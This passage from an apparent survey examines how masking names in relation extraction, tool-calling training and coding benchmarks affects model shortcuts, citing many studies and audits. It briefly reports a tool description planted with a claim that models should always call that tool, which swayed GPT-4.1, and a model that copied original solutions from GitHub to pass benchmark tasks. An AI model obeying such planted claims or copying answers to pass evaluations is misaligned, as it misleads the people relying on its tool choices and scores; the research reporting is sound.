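RoBERTa's score probably fell partly because the placeholders were new tokens, whose meaning the model had to learn from scratch. When Zhou and Chen kept the names and added their types, RoBERTa scored 71.0 if the types were marked with new tokens and 74.6 if they were marked with ordinary words and punctuation. As with look-alike variable names, an unfamiliar replacement can lower a score even when no information is missing.

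### What the type gives away

A placeholder that gives an entity's type can itself be a shortcut cue. Only one of TACRED's relations connects a person with a religion, so a model can guess the relation from the placeholders PERSON and RELIGION without using the rest of the sentence.

Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, ran a TACRED-trained model on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both a person and a religion. The model classified the religion as the person's own in 8,156 of them. The researchers checked 100 of these classifications and found that 42 were wrong.

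Rosenman and colleagues found a similar problem when several people appeared in one sentence. If a text states that Ed was born in 1561, the son of John, a model that relies on the word "born", a person and a date may give 1561 as John's birth year. The researchers collected 10,844 test items of this kind. One model was right 89.7% of the time when the relation held but only 42.5% of the time when it didn't. The researchers had used this model to find difficult sentences, so its score may be unusually low, but three others also did worse when the relation was absent.

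Typed placeholders would leave this shortcut in place, but better training data can reduce it. After Rosenman and colleagues added half of their new items to the training data, the first model's accuracy on absent relations in the other half rose from 41.6% to 83.4%.

### Swapping in other names

A renaming test can also replace each name with a real name of the same type, so that the sentence stays natural.

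*How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023) replaced the names of people and organisations with others from Wikipedia. With the new names, the score of LUKE, a model designed to use information about named things, fell from 72.7 to 45.0, a drop of 38%, although the paper's table gives 44%. When LUKE was trained with typed placeholders, it scored about 45 with both the original and the new names.

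The drop is close to a worst case, because the method keeps drawing new names for an item, up to 200 times, for as long as the model answers correctly. If 1% of random names would make a model fail on a particular item, the chance of finding at least one in 200 draws is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

Newer results show smaller drops. In *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) also replaced names with others from Wikipedia, but they don't mention redrawing the replacements until the model failed. The table shows LUKE's F1 scores.

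| Dataset | Trained with names, original test | Trained with names, new names | Trained with masking, original test | Trained with masking, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED (general) | 71.1 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| REFinD (financial) | 75.0 | 73.4 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| BioRED (biomedical) | 56.9 | 51.8 | 53.2 | 40.2 |

The model trained with real names did better than the masked model on all three datasets, even though masking was supposed to help with unfamiliar names. Swapping the names also lowered the masked model's score by 13 points on BioRED. This is odd, because the swap should have little effect if placeholders hide both the old and the new names. The swap may have changed other parts of the text too.

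Mensah and colleagues got better results by blurring the names' internal representations than by hiding the names completely. With the new names, the blurring method scored 66.5 on TACRED, 74.8 on REFinD and 58.7 on BioRED.

### Finding cue words before removing them

Researchers can use these methods only if they already suspect that names are shortcut cues. Counting how often each word appears with a label can find other candidates, but it can't separate shortcut cues from real evidence. In film reviews, both "Spielberg" and "terrific" may appear often with positive ratings, though only "terrific" expresses an opinion.

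Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, developed an automatic method with three steps:

1. Measure how much attention a trained model gives each word when it makes its decision, and lower the scores of rare words, which can look important by accident.
2. Run the same model on a second dataset, such as restaurant reviews. Put both sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract the second from the first.
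3. Replace each remaining candidate with similar words. If the model's accuracy changes a lot, the word is probably a shortcut.

Suppose "Spielberg" scores 0.9 for films and 0.1 for restaurants, while "good" scores 0.9 and 0.85. The differences are 0.8 and 0.05, so only "Spielberg" remains a strong candidate. The third step is needed because a word like "delicious" also matters in only one dataset but is real evidence there. Replacing "delicious" with a synonym should leave the model's answer unchanged, while replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name may reverse it.

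Three people then judged whether each of the top 50 words was a shortcut. The share they confirmed after each step varied widely:

| Reviews | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants and other businesses | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The kitchen list included many brand names, such as Cuisinart and Pyrex. About two-thirds of the words on the final film list were not shortcuts, so masking them all would have removed much useful text. The method can also miss a cue that works equally well in both datasets.

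During training, Wang and colleagues masked only the words that people had confirmed as shortcuts, and accuracy on other kinds of reviews changed by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. In a separate test, they masked words such as "he" and "she" in short biographies that a model used to tell surgeons from other physicians. The accuracy gap between men and women shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9, but mainly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%. When they masked the words in both training and testing, the gap was 4.6 points.

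### What a placeholder has to keep

Placeholders should preserve which mentions refer to the same person. If every name becomes PERSON, readers can't tell people apart in a sentence that mentions several. Numbered markers such as PERSON1 and PERSON2 keep them distinct, as long as each person has the same marker throughout the document. The numbers should still change between documents, because a marker that always refers to the same person works as a name.

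A placeholder's type should be specific enough for the task. Some TACRED labels depend on whether a place is a state or a country, and PLACE would hide that difference. But a very specific type may reveal the answer, so a types-only baseline is a useful check before choosing the categories.

The sentence also has to remain grammatical. In the Clarkson article, one marker replaced the adjective "British", so treating every marker as a noun would be a mistake. Pronouns matter when the replacements are real names. If a woman's name replaces Clarkson's, the "his" in "his lawyer" may seem to refer to someone else.

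Replacing names depends on software that finds and classifies them, and its mistakes become part of the data. A missed name leaves the cue in place. If the software catches each mention 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all ten mentions of a person is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A placeholder with the wrong type is worse than one with no type, because it gives the model false information.

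Wang, Hooi and colleagues found wrong name boundaries or types in more than 10% of TACRED's test examples. One example labelled Bank of America as a person, and another labelled the word "his" as an organisation. Replacing Bank of America with a typed placeholder would have produced a company "now owned by PERSON". The researchers ran a second name finder, checked the disagreements by hand and removed the faulty examples. This left 12,419 test examples, about a fifth fewer than the original 15,509. Manchanda and Shivaswamy used large language models to find names because these were more accurate than standard name-recognition tools in their early tests.

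## Does hiding tool names in training make models read the descriptions?

Unlike most news articles, a list of software tools usually explains the names it mentions. The entry for `get_weather`, for example, includes a sentence about what the tool does. With a placeholder in place of the name, a model could still choose the right tool, but only if it had learned to read that sentence.

### How a model calls a tool

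Function calling lets a language model use outside software, such as a weather service or a company database. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools. Each entry in the list gives the tool's name, a description and its parameters, which are the inputs the tool needs. Each parameter also has a name and a description.

The model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments, which are the values for the tool's parameters. If someone asks for tomorrow's weather in Oslo, the right call might be `get_weather(city="Oslo", day="tomorrow")`. If no tool on the list fits the request, the model should not call any.

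If weather requests always go with `get_weather` in the training data, a model can learn that link and ignore the description. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, describe three ways this can go wrong with new tools:

- A familiar tool name has a new function. In training, `fetch_data` retrieves user records from a database. In a new list it retrieves data from an outside service, but the model still chooses it for database requests.
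- A familiar parameter has a new format. The model has learned to give `timeout` as a whole number of seconds, but the new tool expects text such as "10s".
- The naming style is unfamiliar. A small model trained on names like `fetch_data` may be less sure of itself when the names look like `FetchData`.

### Wrong names do more harm than meaningless ones

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 105 requests, then changed the names in the tool lists but kept the descriptions. Three university students did the same tasks. The table shows how often the students and two of the models chose the right tool.

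| Change to the list | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 80.0% | 88.6% |
| Typing errors in names | 59.0% | 77.1% | 88.6% |
| Names reversed or replaced with random strings | 69.5% | 84.3% | 88.6% |
| Names shuffled, or parameters added | 56.2% | 60.0% | 85.7% |
| Changes to both tools and parameters | 53.3% | 58.1% | 85.7% |

GPT-4 scored slightly higher with some meaningless names than with the original ones. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers shuffled the names, so that each tool kept its own description but had another tool's name. Only half of the items behind that lower score had shuffled tool names, while the rest had changes to the parameters, which barely affected the choice of tool. If GPT-4 got about 80% of the parameter items right, it got only about 40% right when the tool names were shuffled.

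The comparison is slightly biased against the shuffled names, because the random strings replaced fewer names. But code models showed the same pattern, performing much better with numbered placeholders than with names taken from another program.

When typing errors changed a tool's name to `predOict_aTge`, the GPT models sometimes corrected it to `predict_age`, which was not on the list. These corrections accounted for about a third of GPT-3.5-turbo's wrong choices at this level.

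### Agents that keep using the old names

Developers often train an agent by teaching a smaller model to imitate recordings of a stronger model completing tasks. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this teaches an agent what its actions do or only what they are called.

Their method, PIPE, is a test that renames the actions in 16 simulated environments, including a shop, a household and a science laboratory. One version replaces the action names with synonyms, so `click` might become `select`, and the other replaces them with symbols such as `z1` and `z2`. A small program rejects the old names and translates the new ones back before they reach the environment, so everything else works as before.

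The table shows scores in WebShop, where an agent looks for a product using two actions, `search` and `click`. The AgentLM models had learned from recordings made in these environments.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM, smallest | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM, middle | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
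| AgentLM, largest | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

All three AgentLM models failed almost completely after two words changed. GPT-5 mini also failed with symbols, so this kind of training is not the only possible cause.

Gu and colleagues then trained other models themselves and tested them before and after, which gives a fairer comparison. In the household environment, training with the original names raised Qwen3-8B's score from 46.0 to 51.0 when it was tested with those names. On the same tasks, its score fell from 47.0 to 36.5 with synonyms and from 52.0 to 37.5 with symbols.

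In the science environment, training still helped when the names changed. It improved Qwen3-8B's score by 26 points with the original names, 12 with synonyms and 9 with symbols. The model had learned something about the tasks, but more than half of the apparent gain depended on the names.

The agents' mistakes show the same dependence. In one household task, an agent tried to `go to` a desk. The environment returned a message that the action was invalid and that the agent should use `navigate to` instead, but the agent next tried to `go to` a drawer. In the science environment, a trained Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters used old names about 13 times per task after the switch to synonyms. The untrained version did so about once every seven tasks.

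Gu and colleagues also gave agents both names for every action and counted which ones they used. For each task, they divided the number of calls with the old name by the number with the new one, adding 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios over *K* tasks:

interface reliance = exp( (1/*K*) Σ ln[ (*n*_old + 1) / (*n*_new + 1) ] ).

A score of 1 means no preference between old and new names. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls with old names in one task and one call with a new name in another. The ratios are 21 and 0.5, and their geometric mean is about 3.2. An ordinary average would be 10.75, almost all of it from the first task.

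In the science environment, training raised the small Gemma model's score from 0.88 to 7.69. But in WebShop, the mid-sized AgentLM model scored 1.00 even though renaming ruined the AgentLM models' results. An agent that uses both names when both are available may still fail when the old one is removed. The formula also gives 1 for a task in which the agent never uses either name successfully, so the score can't replace a renaming test.

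The researchers think agents rely on names most when they have to learn many actions from little data. The science environment has 26 action names, while a crafting game that showed little damage has only three. WebShop has two actions, so it doesn't fit this explanation well.

Longer training sometimes helped. Over eight passes through the data, Qwen3-8B's score on database tasks at first rose with the original tool names and fell with the new ones, but the score with the new names later recovered. In the science environment, the gap between the two scores never closed. A developer who tracked only the score with the original names could therefore pick the version of the model that depended on them most.

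General-purpose models also favour certain tool names. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave six models requests without a tool list and sampled ten answers to each request. Depending on the model, the most common choice of tool made up an average of 61% to 78% of the answers. When they replaced the correct tool on a list with an equivalent one under a different name, the rate of wrong choices rose from 22.8% to 50.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 19.4% to 47.6% for Qwen3.5-9B.

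### How function masking works

Lin and colleagues tried to prevent this dependence by hiding the names during training. They call the method function masking, and Hammer is the family of small models they trained with it. For each masked training example, they:

1. replace the tool names with random strings;
2. replace the parameter names with random strings;
3. randomise any default values and move them into the parameters' descriptions;
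4. make the same replacements in the label, which is the correct call.

Here is how this might change one example:

```text
BEFORE
Tool:        get_weather(city, unit="celsius")
Description: Returns the forecast for a place.
  city:      Name of the town or city.
  unit:      Temperature unit.
Label:       get_weather(city="Oslo")

AFTER
Tool:        qZ7fk(p3x, v8d)
Description: Returns the forecast for a place.
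  p3x:       Name of the town or city.
  v8d:       Temperature unit. Default: kelvin.
Label:       qZ7fk(p3x="Oslo")
```

Without the last step, the label would still be `get_weather`, and the model would learn to call tools that are not on the list. The last step makes the model copy a string from the list, and the description is the best guide to which one.

### Did masking make the models less dependent on names?

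Lin and colleagues ran a renaming test on Seal-Tools, a collection of 4,076 automatically generated tools. They replaced the tool and parameter names in the test set with random strings and kept the descriptions, which contained everything the model needed. The score of xLAM-1B-fc, an existing function-calling model, dropped a lot, while Hammer's dropped much less.

This is good evidence that Hammer could work without meaningful names. But Hammer had already been trained on random strings, so part of its advantage may have come from familiarity with them. A test with misleading names would be harder.

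A second experiment varied the share of masked training examples. The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B on Seal-Tools for one pass through the data, then tested it on new Seal-Tools examples and on API-Bank, a separate benchmark. A very high share of masked examples slowed learning on Seal-Tools, but more masking improved results on API-Bank.

One would expect this trade-off if the automatically generated names in Seal-Tools share a convention that API-Bank doesn't follow. But the models made only one pass through the data, so the heavily masked ones may have needed more training to catch up on Seal-Tools.

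### How much of Hammer's success came from masking?

Hammer's 7-billion-parameter version scored 83.9% on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test, compared with 79.4% for xLAM-7B-fc. The difference can't be credited to masking alone, because the two started from different base models and Lin and colleagues also added 7,500 training examples with no suitable tool.

The researchers created examples with no correct tool by removing the correct one from the list in existing examples and changing the label to an empty list. They had found that as a model got better at calling tools, it also became more likely to call one when it shouldn't. In a separate experiment with 10,000 training examples, overall results were best when about 10% were of this kind.

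A closer comparison uses the same base model, DeepSeek-Coder, and the same original training data. Across several other benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Hammer's method had an average F1 score of 74.9 for complete calls, compared with 67.7 for xLAM-7B-fc. The smaller versions scored 70.9 and 66.8, respectively. These gains still combine the effects of masking and the extra examples, and the training settings may also have differed.

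### The cues that masking leaves behind

Models can also favor a tool because of its position in the list, a preference that random names would not remove. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools that were identical except for a "1" or "2" at the end of the name. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76.7% and 0%.

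The set of tools can also make the choice too easy. If only one tool in a training list is about weather, the model can find it from a single word in the description, without using details such as whether the tool is out of date or covers only the current day.

One response is to vary the whole list during training. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models and found that accuracy fell by about 40 points when information about cost or speed was misleading or conflicted with the names. A typical mistake was to choose a tool with a name that suggested it was cheap or fast, even though its description listed a higher cost.

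The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on altered lists and requests, some of them with misleading names and descriptions. It dropped 33.1 points on the cost and speed tests, compared with 45.0 for a model trained on ordinary lists. Accuracy on ordinary lists stayed about the same.

The benefit was much smaller for kinds of change the model hadn't practised with. When the researchers left the cost and speed examples out of training but kept the other alterations, accuracy on the cost and speed tests rose only from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when those examples were included. This is a serious limitation, because a developer can't foresee every way future tool lists will differ.

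### Training a model to make the same choice twice

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, propose Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR). Training on varied tool lists scores each answer separately, but CIPR also compares the model's choices on two versions of the same list and penalises the model when they differ.

The method starts by replacing every name with a neutral placeholder, so `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`. Unlike function masking, it does this when the model is in use as well as in training. A translation layer replaces the names before the model sees them, then restores the original names in the model's call so that the real tool can run.

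Next, it makes an altered copy of each training list:

1. Every tool gets a degraded twin, a copy that is worse in some way. The twin's description might add that the tool is slow or out of date, or the twin might lack a parameter the task needs.
2. All the tools get new placeholder names.
3. The tools and their parameters go into a random order.

The model can no longer pick the right tool by a familiar name or a fixed position, so it has to read the descriptions and parameters closely to tell nearly identical tools apart.

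Finally, the method compares the probabilities the model gives to matching tools in the two lists. The program that made the copy keeps track of which tools match (for example, `function_01` in one list and `function_42` in the other), so nobody has to label the pairs.

### How the penalty works

The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *p* is the model's probability for a tool in the altered list and *q* its probability for the same tool in the neutral list, then

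*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *q*),

where the sum covers all the tools and the option of calling none. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise.

Suppose there are two tools, a forecast and a calendar, and the model always calls one of them. With the neutral list, it gives the forecast a probability of 0.9 and the calendar 0.1. After the tools get new placeholder names, the probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

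0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.243 + 0.555 = 0.311.

If the probabilities had changed only to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would be 0.044. Tripling the shift here makes the divergence about seven times as large.

A degraded twin exists only in the altered list, so its probability in the neutral list is zero. Because the formula would then divide by zero, the researchers replaced the zero with a very small number. If that number is 10⁻¹², giving the twin a probability of 0.1 would add about 2.5 to the divergence, so training strongly discourages the model from choosing the twin.

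CIPR makes this comparison in two ways. The first takes an answer the model has already written, swaps in new placeholder names, and checks whether the probabilities change at each point where the model chose a tool. The second has the model write a separate answer for each list, since a list with twins may call for different reasoning, and compares the average probabilities.

The penalty pulls the model's choices on the altered list towards its choices on the neutral list. By itself, it wouldn't teach the model to choose the correct tool, because choosing the same wrong tool both times also gives a divergence of zero. The model has to learn that from the ordinary reward for correct calls.

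### What the tests found

Tajdini and colleagues tested the method on 2,501 BFCL items, using changes that were not in the training data. Some added typos to the request or misleading tools to the list. Others added a slower or more expensive version of the correct tool. For the models that saw real names, this worse version had the familiar name and the better one had a new name.

In half of the cost and speed tests, the user asked for a cheap or fast tool. In the other half, the user asked only for a short description of the tools before the model chose. The table shows the percentage of fully correct calls.

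| Model and training | Ordinary list | Typing errors, extra tools | Cost and speed, preference stated | Cost and speed, no preference stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | | | | |
| Untrained | 63.7 | 59.9 | 24.2 | 17.7 |
| Standard training | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 |
| Varied tool lists | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 |
| CIPR | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 |
| **Qwen3.5-4B** | | | | |
| Untrained | 84.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 55.3 |
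| Standard training | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 60.2 |
| Varied tool lists | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 70.7 |
| CIPR | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 73.0 |

"Untrained" here means without the extra training in tool use. The untrained and standard models received the real names, while the other two received placeholders.

According to the paper's summary, changing the tool list reduces accuracy by "nearly 25%" and CIPR recovers "10.5%". Both figures appear to be percentage points from the last column for Qwen3.5-4B. With standard training, the model scored 84.8% on the ordinary list and 60.2% on the altered one, a drop of 24.6 points, or 29% of the original score. The 10.5 figure matches the gain from varied tool lists, which raised accuracy from 60.2% to 70.7%. CIPR raised it by 12.8 points, about half of the drop.

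Only a small part of that gain came from the penalty. In the last column, CIPR beat varied tool lists by 2.3 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 2.7 for Qwen2.5-3B. The 95% confidence intervals extend up to 2 points either side of each score, and the researchers trained each model only once, so another run might give a different gap.

Placeholders alone were not enough either. Hiding the names from the standard Qwen3.5-4B model, which hadn't trained with placeholders, lowered its score in the last column from 60.2% to 52.3%. The same change raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 20.9% to 33.5%. The scores with hidden names average two tool orders, whereas the scores with real names use only the order with the better tool first.

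The degraded twins had a larger effect than the penalty. Removing them lowered CIPR's score for Qwen2.5-3B with a stated preference from 53.6% to 48.1%. When the researchers used one similar extra tool and no reordering, the model scored 70.8% if the correct tool came first and 16.5% if the worse one did. It had learned to choose tools by position, even though it couldn't see any real names.

The no-preference test also depends on a judgement about what counts as correct. Choosing the cheaper of two otherwise identical tools is sensible, but the user didn't ask for it. In one case, the CIPR model compared the two prices, recommended the cheaper tool and asked whether to go ahead. The scoring program marked this wrong because the model hadn't called a tool.

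### Does the trained model ignore names?

The CIPR model used the descriptions better when tool names were hidden, but it went back to relying on the names when the real ones were restored. On the cost and speed tests with a stated preference and the better tool first, Qwen2.5-3B trained with CIPR scored 60.5% with placeholders but only 28.7% with real names. Standard training scored 29.6% with real names, so CIPR did nothing to stop the model from choosing the wrong tool because its name was familiar.

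An experiment on WebShop was more encouraging. When Tajdini and colleagues renamed `search` and `click` as `find` and `press`, the smallest AgentLM model's score fell from 78.9 to 5.5, much as Gu and colleagues had found. After training with CIPR, it scored 76.0 with the synonyms visible. But when they swapped the two names, so that each suggested the other action, the model scored zero before and after training.

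Oddly, the original AgentLM model scored 75.7 with the neutral placeholders, although it had never trained with them. It had failed with ordinary synonyms and, in PIPE, with symbols like `z1`. The two studies set up their tests differently, and how the actions are presented to an agent may matter as much as whether their names have a meaning.

### What hiding the names costs

Names can still be useful when the descriptions are good. Tajdini and colleagues also tested their models on RoTBench, grading the whole call. The largest CIPR model, with 9 billion parameters, scored 57.1% on the unaltered lists with real names and 46.7% with placeholders. On the altered lists, Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.0% when trained on varied lists and 39.7% when trained with CIPR, using placeholders in both cases.

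CIPR's results on longer tasks were also weaker. In τ²-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline or shop customer over several turns. With ordinary tool lists, Qwen3.5-4B scored 68.0 on the airline tasks after CIPR and 76.0 after standard training. On the shop tasks, the scores were 57.3 and 66.7. Standard training also scored higher in all the altered versions. CIPR's scores changed less when the lists changed, but they were already lower with the ordinary lists. The samples were small, with a margin of error of 12 to 14 points for the airline tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

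Without names, the model depends on descriptions that may be missing, vague or wrong. It couldn't tell apart two tools with blank descriptions and similar parameters. Descriptions can also promote a tool. Faghih and colleagues added a sentence to the description of one of two identical tools, claiming that it was the most effective and that models should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used that tool correctly in 78.3% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the other. A model that pays more attention to descriptions might be easier to influence with such claims, though nobody in these studies tested that.

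CIPR's penalty covers only the choice of tool, not the arguments. After CIPR training, Qwen3.5-4B got the arguments wrong 11.6% of the time when it chose the right tool on the no-preference tests, compared with 12.1% after standard training.

The translation layer adds maintenance work. It has to replace names consistently in the tool list, the user's request and the earlier conversation, then restore the real names in every call. If a tool's description mentions another tool by its real name, the layer would have to replace that too, or the description would use a name that is no longer on the list.

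Qi and colleagues left the names visible. Their method, EscapeGuard, checks for internal signs that the tool the model tends to choose conflicts with the current list. If it finds them, it increases the weight the model gives to the names and descriptions on that list. This lowered the average error rate across six versions of the tool lists by 23.7 points without further training, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. Five earlier methods reduced errors on the version they were tuned on, but increased them on others enough that all five had a higher average error rate than the original model.

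Hiding a name also works only if a program can put the real one back. That is simple for an existing tool, but not for a function that a coding agent still has to write and that a test will call by a particular name.

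## Which names must a coding benchmark disclose?

Many benchmarks for coding agents use real software projects. The agent receives a copy of the project and a description of a problem, often a bug report from GitHub. It edits the project, and the benchmark then runs tests that the agent has never seen. Some should fail on the original code and pass on the edited code, while others check that the agent hasn't broken anything.

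The tests come from the change that originally solved the problem, so they use the names its author chose. In one task, a user of Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, wanted its diagrams to show type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The original solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the task description doesn't mention. An agent that called its function `read_type_hint` could draw the diagrams correctly, but Python would stop with an error when the test file tried to import `get_annotation`, before running any of the tests.

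This is the opposite of label leakage, where the input reveals the answer. Here the task omits a name that the agent cannot infer. Disclosing the name would fix this, but a description detailed enough to prevent every such failure may also reveal the solution.

### How many tasks depend on unstated details?

The Pylint example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 Python tasks that engineers selected in 2024, partly to avoid unfair tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 49 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not specify. Those tasks make up about 10% of the full benchmark, but OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

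OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The task descriptions include written requirements and a list of interfaces, meaning the new functions and how to call them. In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Two later audits checked more closely whether task descriptions matched the tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to assess whether every reasonable correct solution would pass, and flagged a task only when both answers were no. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) combined automated audits with reviews by 23 engineers.

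| Audit | Tasks | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | 138 hard tasks from Verified | Tests that insist on unstated implementation details | 35.5% |
| OpenAI, July | 731 from Pro | Tasks broken for any reason | 27.4% (agent-assisted review), 34.1% (engineers) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500 from Verified | Tests that reject some reasonable solutions | 23% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 from Pro | Tests that reject some reasonable solutions | 35% |
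| Dan and colleagues | 731 from Pro | Tests that need unstated behaviour, names or files | 19% |

None of these figures is limited to names. The closest is Aggarwal and Hu's most serious grade, which covers tests that depend on an unstated new name, a private function or an arbitrary internal value. They gave this grade to 39 tasks in Verified (8%) and 115 in Pro (16%). Their judges wrongly flagged only 4% of the Verified tasks known to be fair, but there was no similar set of fair tasks for checking the Pro figure.

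According to *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), a study of how much benchmarks should disclose, Jatin Ganhotra used the term "hidden naming contracts" in an April 2026 blog post for tests that require a name found in neither the task description nor the existing code. The study looked at 131 Pro tasks selected for introducing new names and found that 66 had at least one new name shared between the solution and its tests. Because of that selection, the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower. Pro's interface lists disclose many such names, so these 66 tasks are not necessarily unfair as published.

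### Unstated names reward memory

An agent can still pass one of these tests if it guesses or remembers the name. One task in Verified involves Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and the correct version was 4.1. OpenAI noticed this while investigating 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved even though the company considered them almost impossible.

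If two models are equally good at programming, the one trained on Django's release notes will do better on this task. Contamination can raise scores on any benchmark, but it matters more when the missing detail is an arbitrary name that programming skill alone can't recover.

An agent with internet access can also look up the name. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

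### Changing the tests or the description

Benchmark developers can either accept more solutions or tell the agent more about what the tests require.

Aggarwal and Hu tried the first approach on Verified. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for flagged tasks, then reran 2,186 failed solutions from the 30 best submissions, and 61% passed. But a looser test can also accept wrong solutions. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the solutions the researchers inspected fixed the reported bug but missed a closely related case. Some of the 61% may be wrong in the same way.

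Naming requirements are especially hard to relax because a test has to call something by name. The Pylint test could generate a diagram and check its contents instead of calling `get_annotation`, but that would require a largely new test.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) proposes grading solutions against written criteria without running tests. A grader that reads the code could accept any sensible name, but the score would then depend on the grader's judgement.

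Dan and colleagues changed the descriptions and kept the hidden tests. Each description had to state any behaviour the tests checked, but not how the original solution produced it. For example, one task asked for a list of installed Mac applications. The test expected `Sample`, but agents returned `Sample.app` because the description didn't mention removing the ending. Adding that instruction fixed the task. When a test depended on how the original author wrote the code, the researchers discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution.

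They also found 22 tasks whose descriptions already revealed too much. One specified which error-handling block the agent should change and where to find it. The corrected version described only which errors the application should report.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to solve each edited task from the new description. This is a good check that a description contains enough information, but it can't detect one that contains too much, because the engineer would pass at least as easily if the text gave away the solution.

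Other benchmark developers make a similar distinction. *Relic* (2026) states that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a task description specifies support for two file formats, the hidden tests can use files the agent has never seen, but they shouldn't require a third format. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) masked excess detail, replacing implementation hints with "[HIDDEN]" in 56 of its 202 task descriptions.

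### A rule for choosing the names

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* separates two choices: which names to disclose and how much to reveal about each one. Its selection rule, DefUse, compares the old project with the original solution and the hidden tests to find new names. It discloses a name only if the code defines it and the tests use it, or the other way round:

disclosed names = (defined in new code ∩ used in new tests) ∪ (defined in new tests ∩ used in new code).

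Here ∩ means that a name is in both sets, and ∪ combines the two results. Suppose a solution defines `get_annotation` and a helper function, `clean_text`, but the tests call only `get_annotation`. DefUse would disclose `get_annotation`, and the agent could give the helper any name or leave it out. The second part of the rule covers cases such as a test that creates a settings object with a new field, `retry_limit`, which the solution has to read by that name.

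The researchers compared DefUse with rules based on three existing benchmarks, using the 131 Pro tasks:

| Rule | Names it discloses | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| DefUse | Defined on one side and used on the other | 1.2 |
| Doc2Feat | Found in both the new code and the new tests | 4.8 |
| FEA-Bench | Every new definition in the code | 7.7 |
| Imitation of SWE-bench Pro | A broad range of names from the changes | 17.2 |

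The average of 1.2 includes the 65 tasks where DefUse disclosed nothing. The other 66 had an average of 2.4 names each.

With the same amount of information about each name, GPT 5.6 Luna solved 91 of the 131 tasks under DefUse and 95 under the rule that disclosed 17.2 names per task. This difference is too small to mean much, since GPT solved 77 of these tasks in one run without hints and 85 in another. Two weaker models benefited more from the longest list. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 29 tasks with it and 17 with DefUse, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 29 and 20.

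The researchers argue that DefUse selects every name that could cause an unfair failure if hidden, and no others. The claim that it selects no others is too strong, because the task description may already state a selected name. DefUse also can't fix tests that are unfair for reasons unrelated to names. For example, one Django task asks only that a date form stop crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but the tests require the exact result "0-0-0".

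### What a short hint says and a longer one gives away

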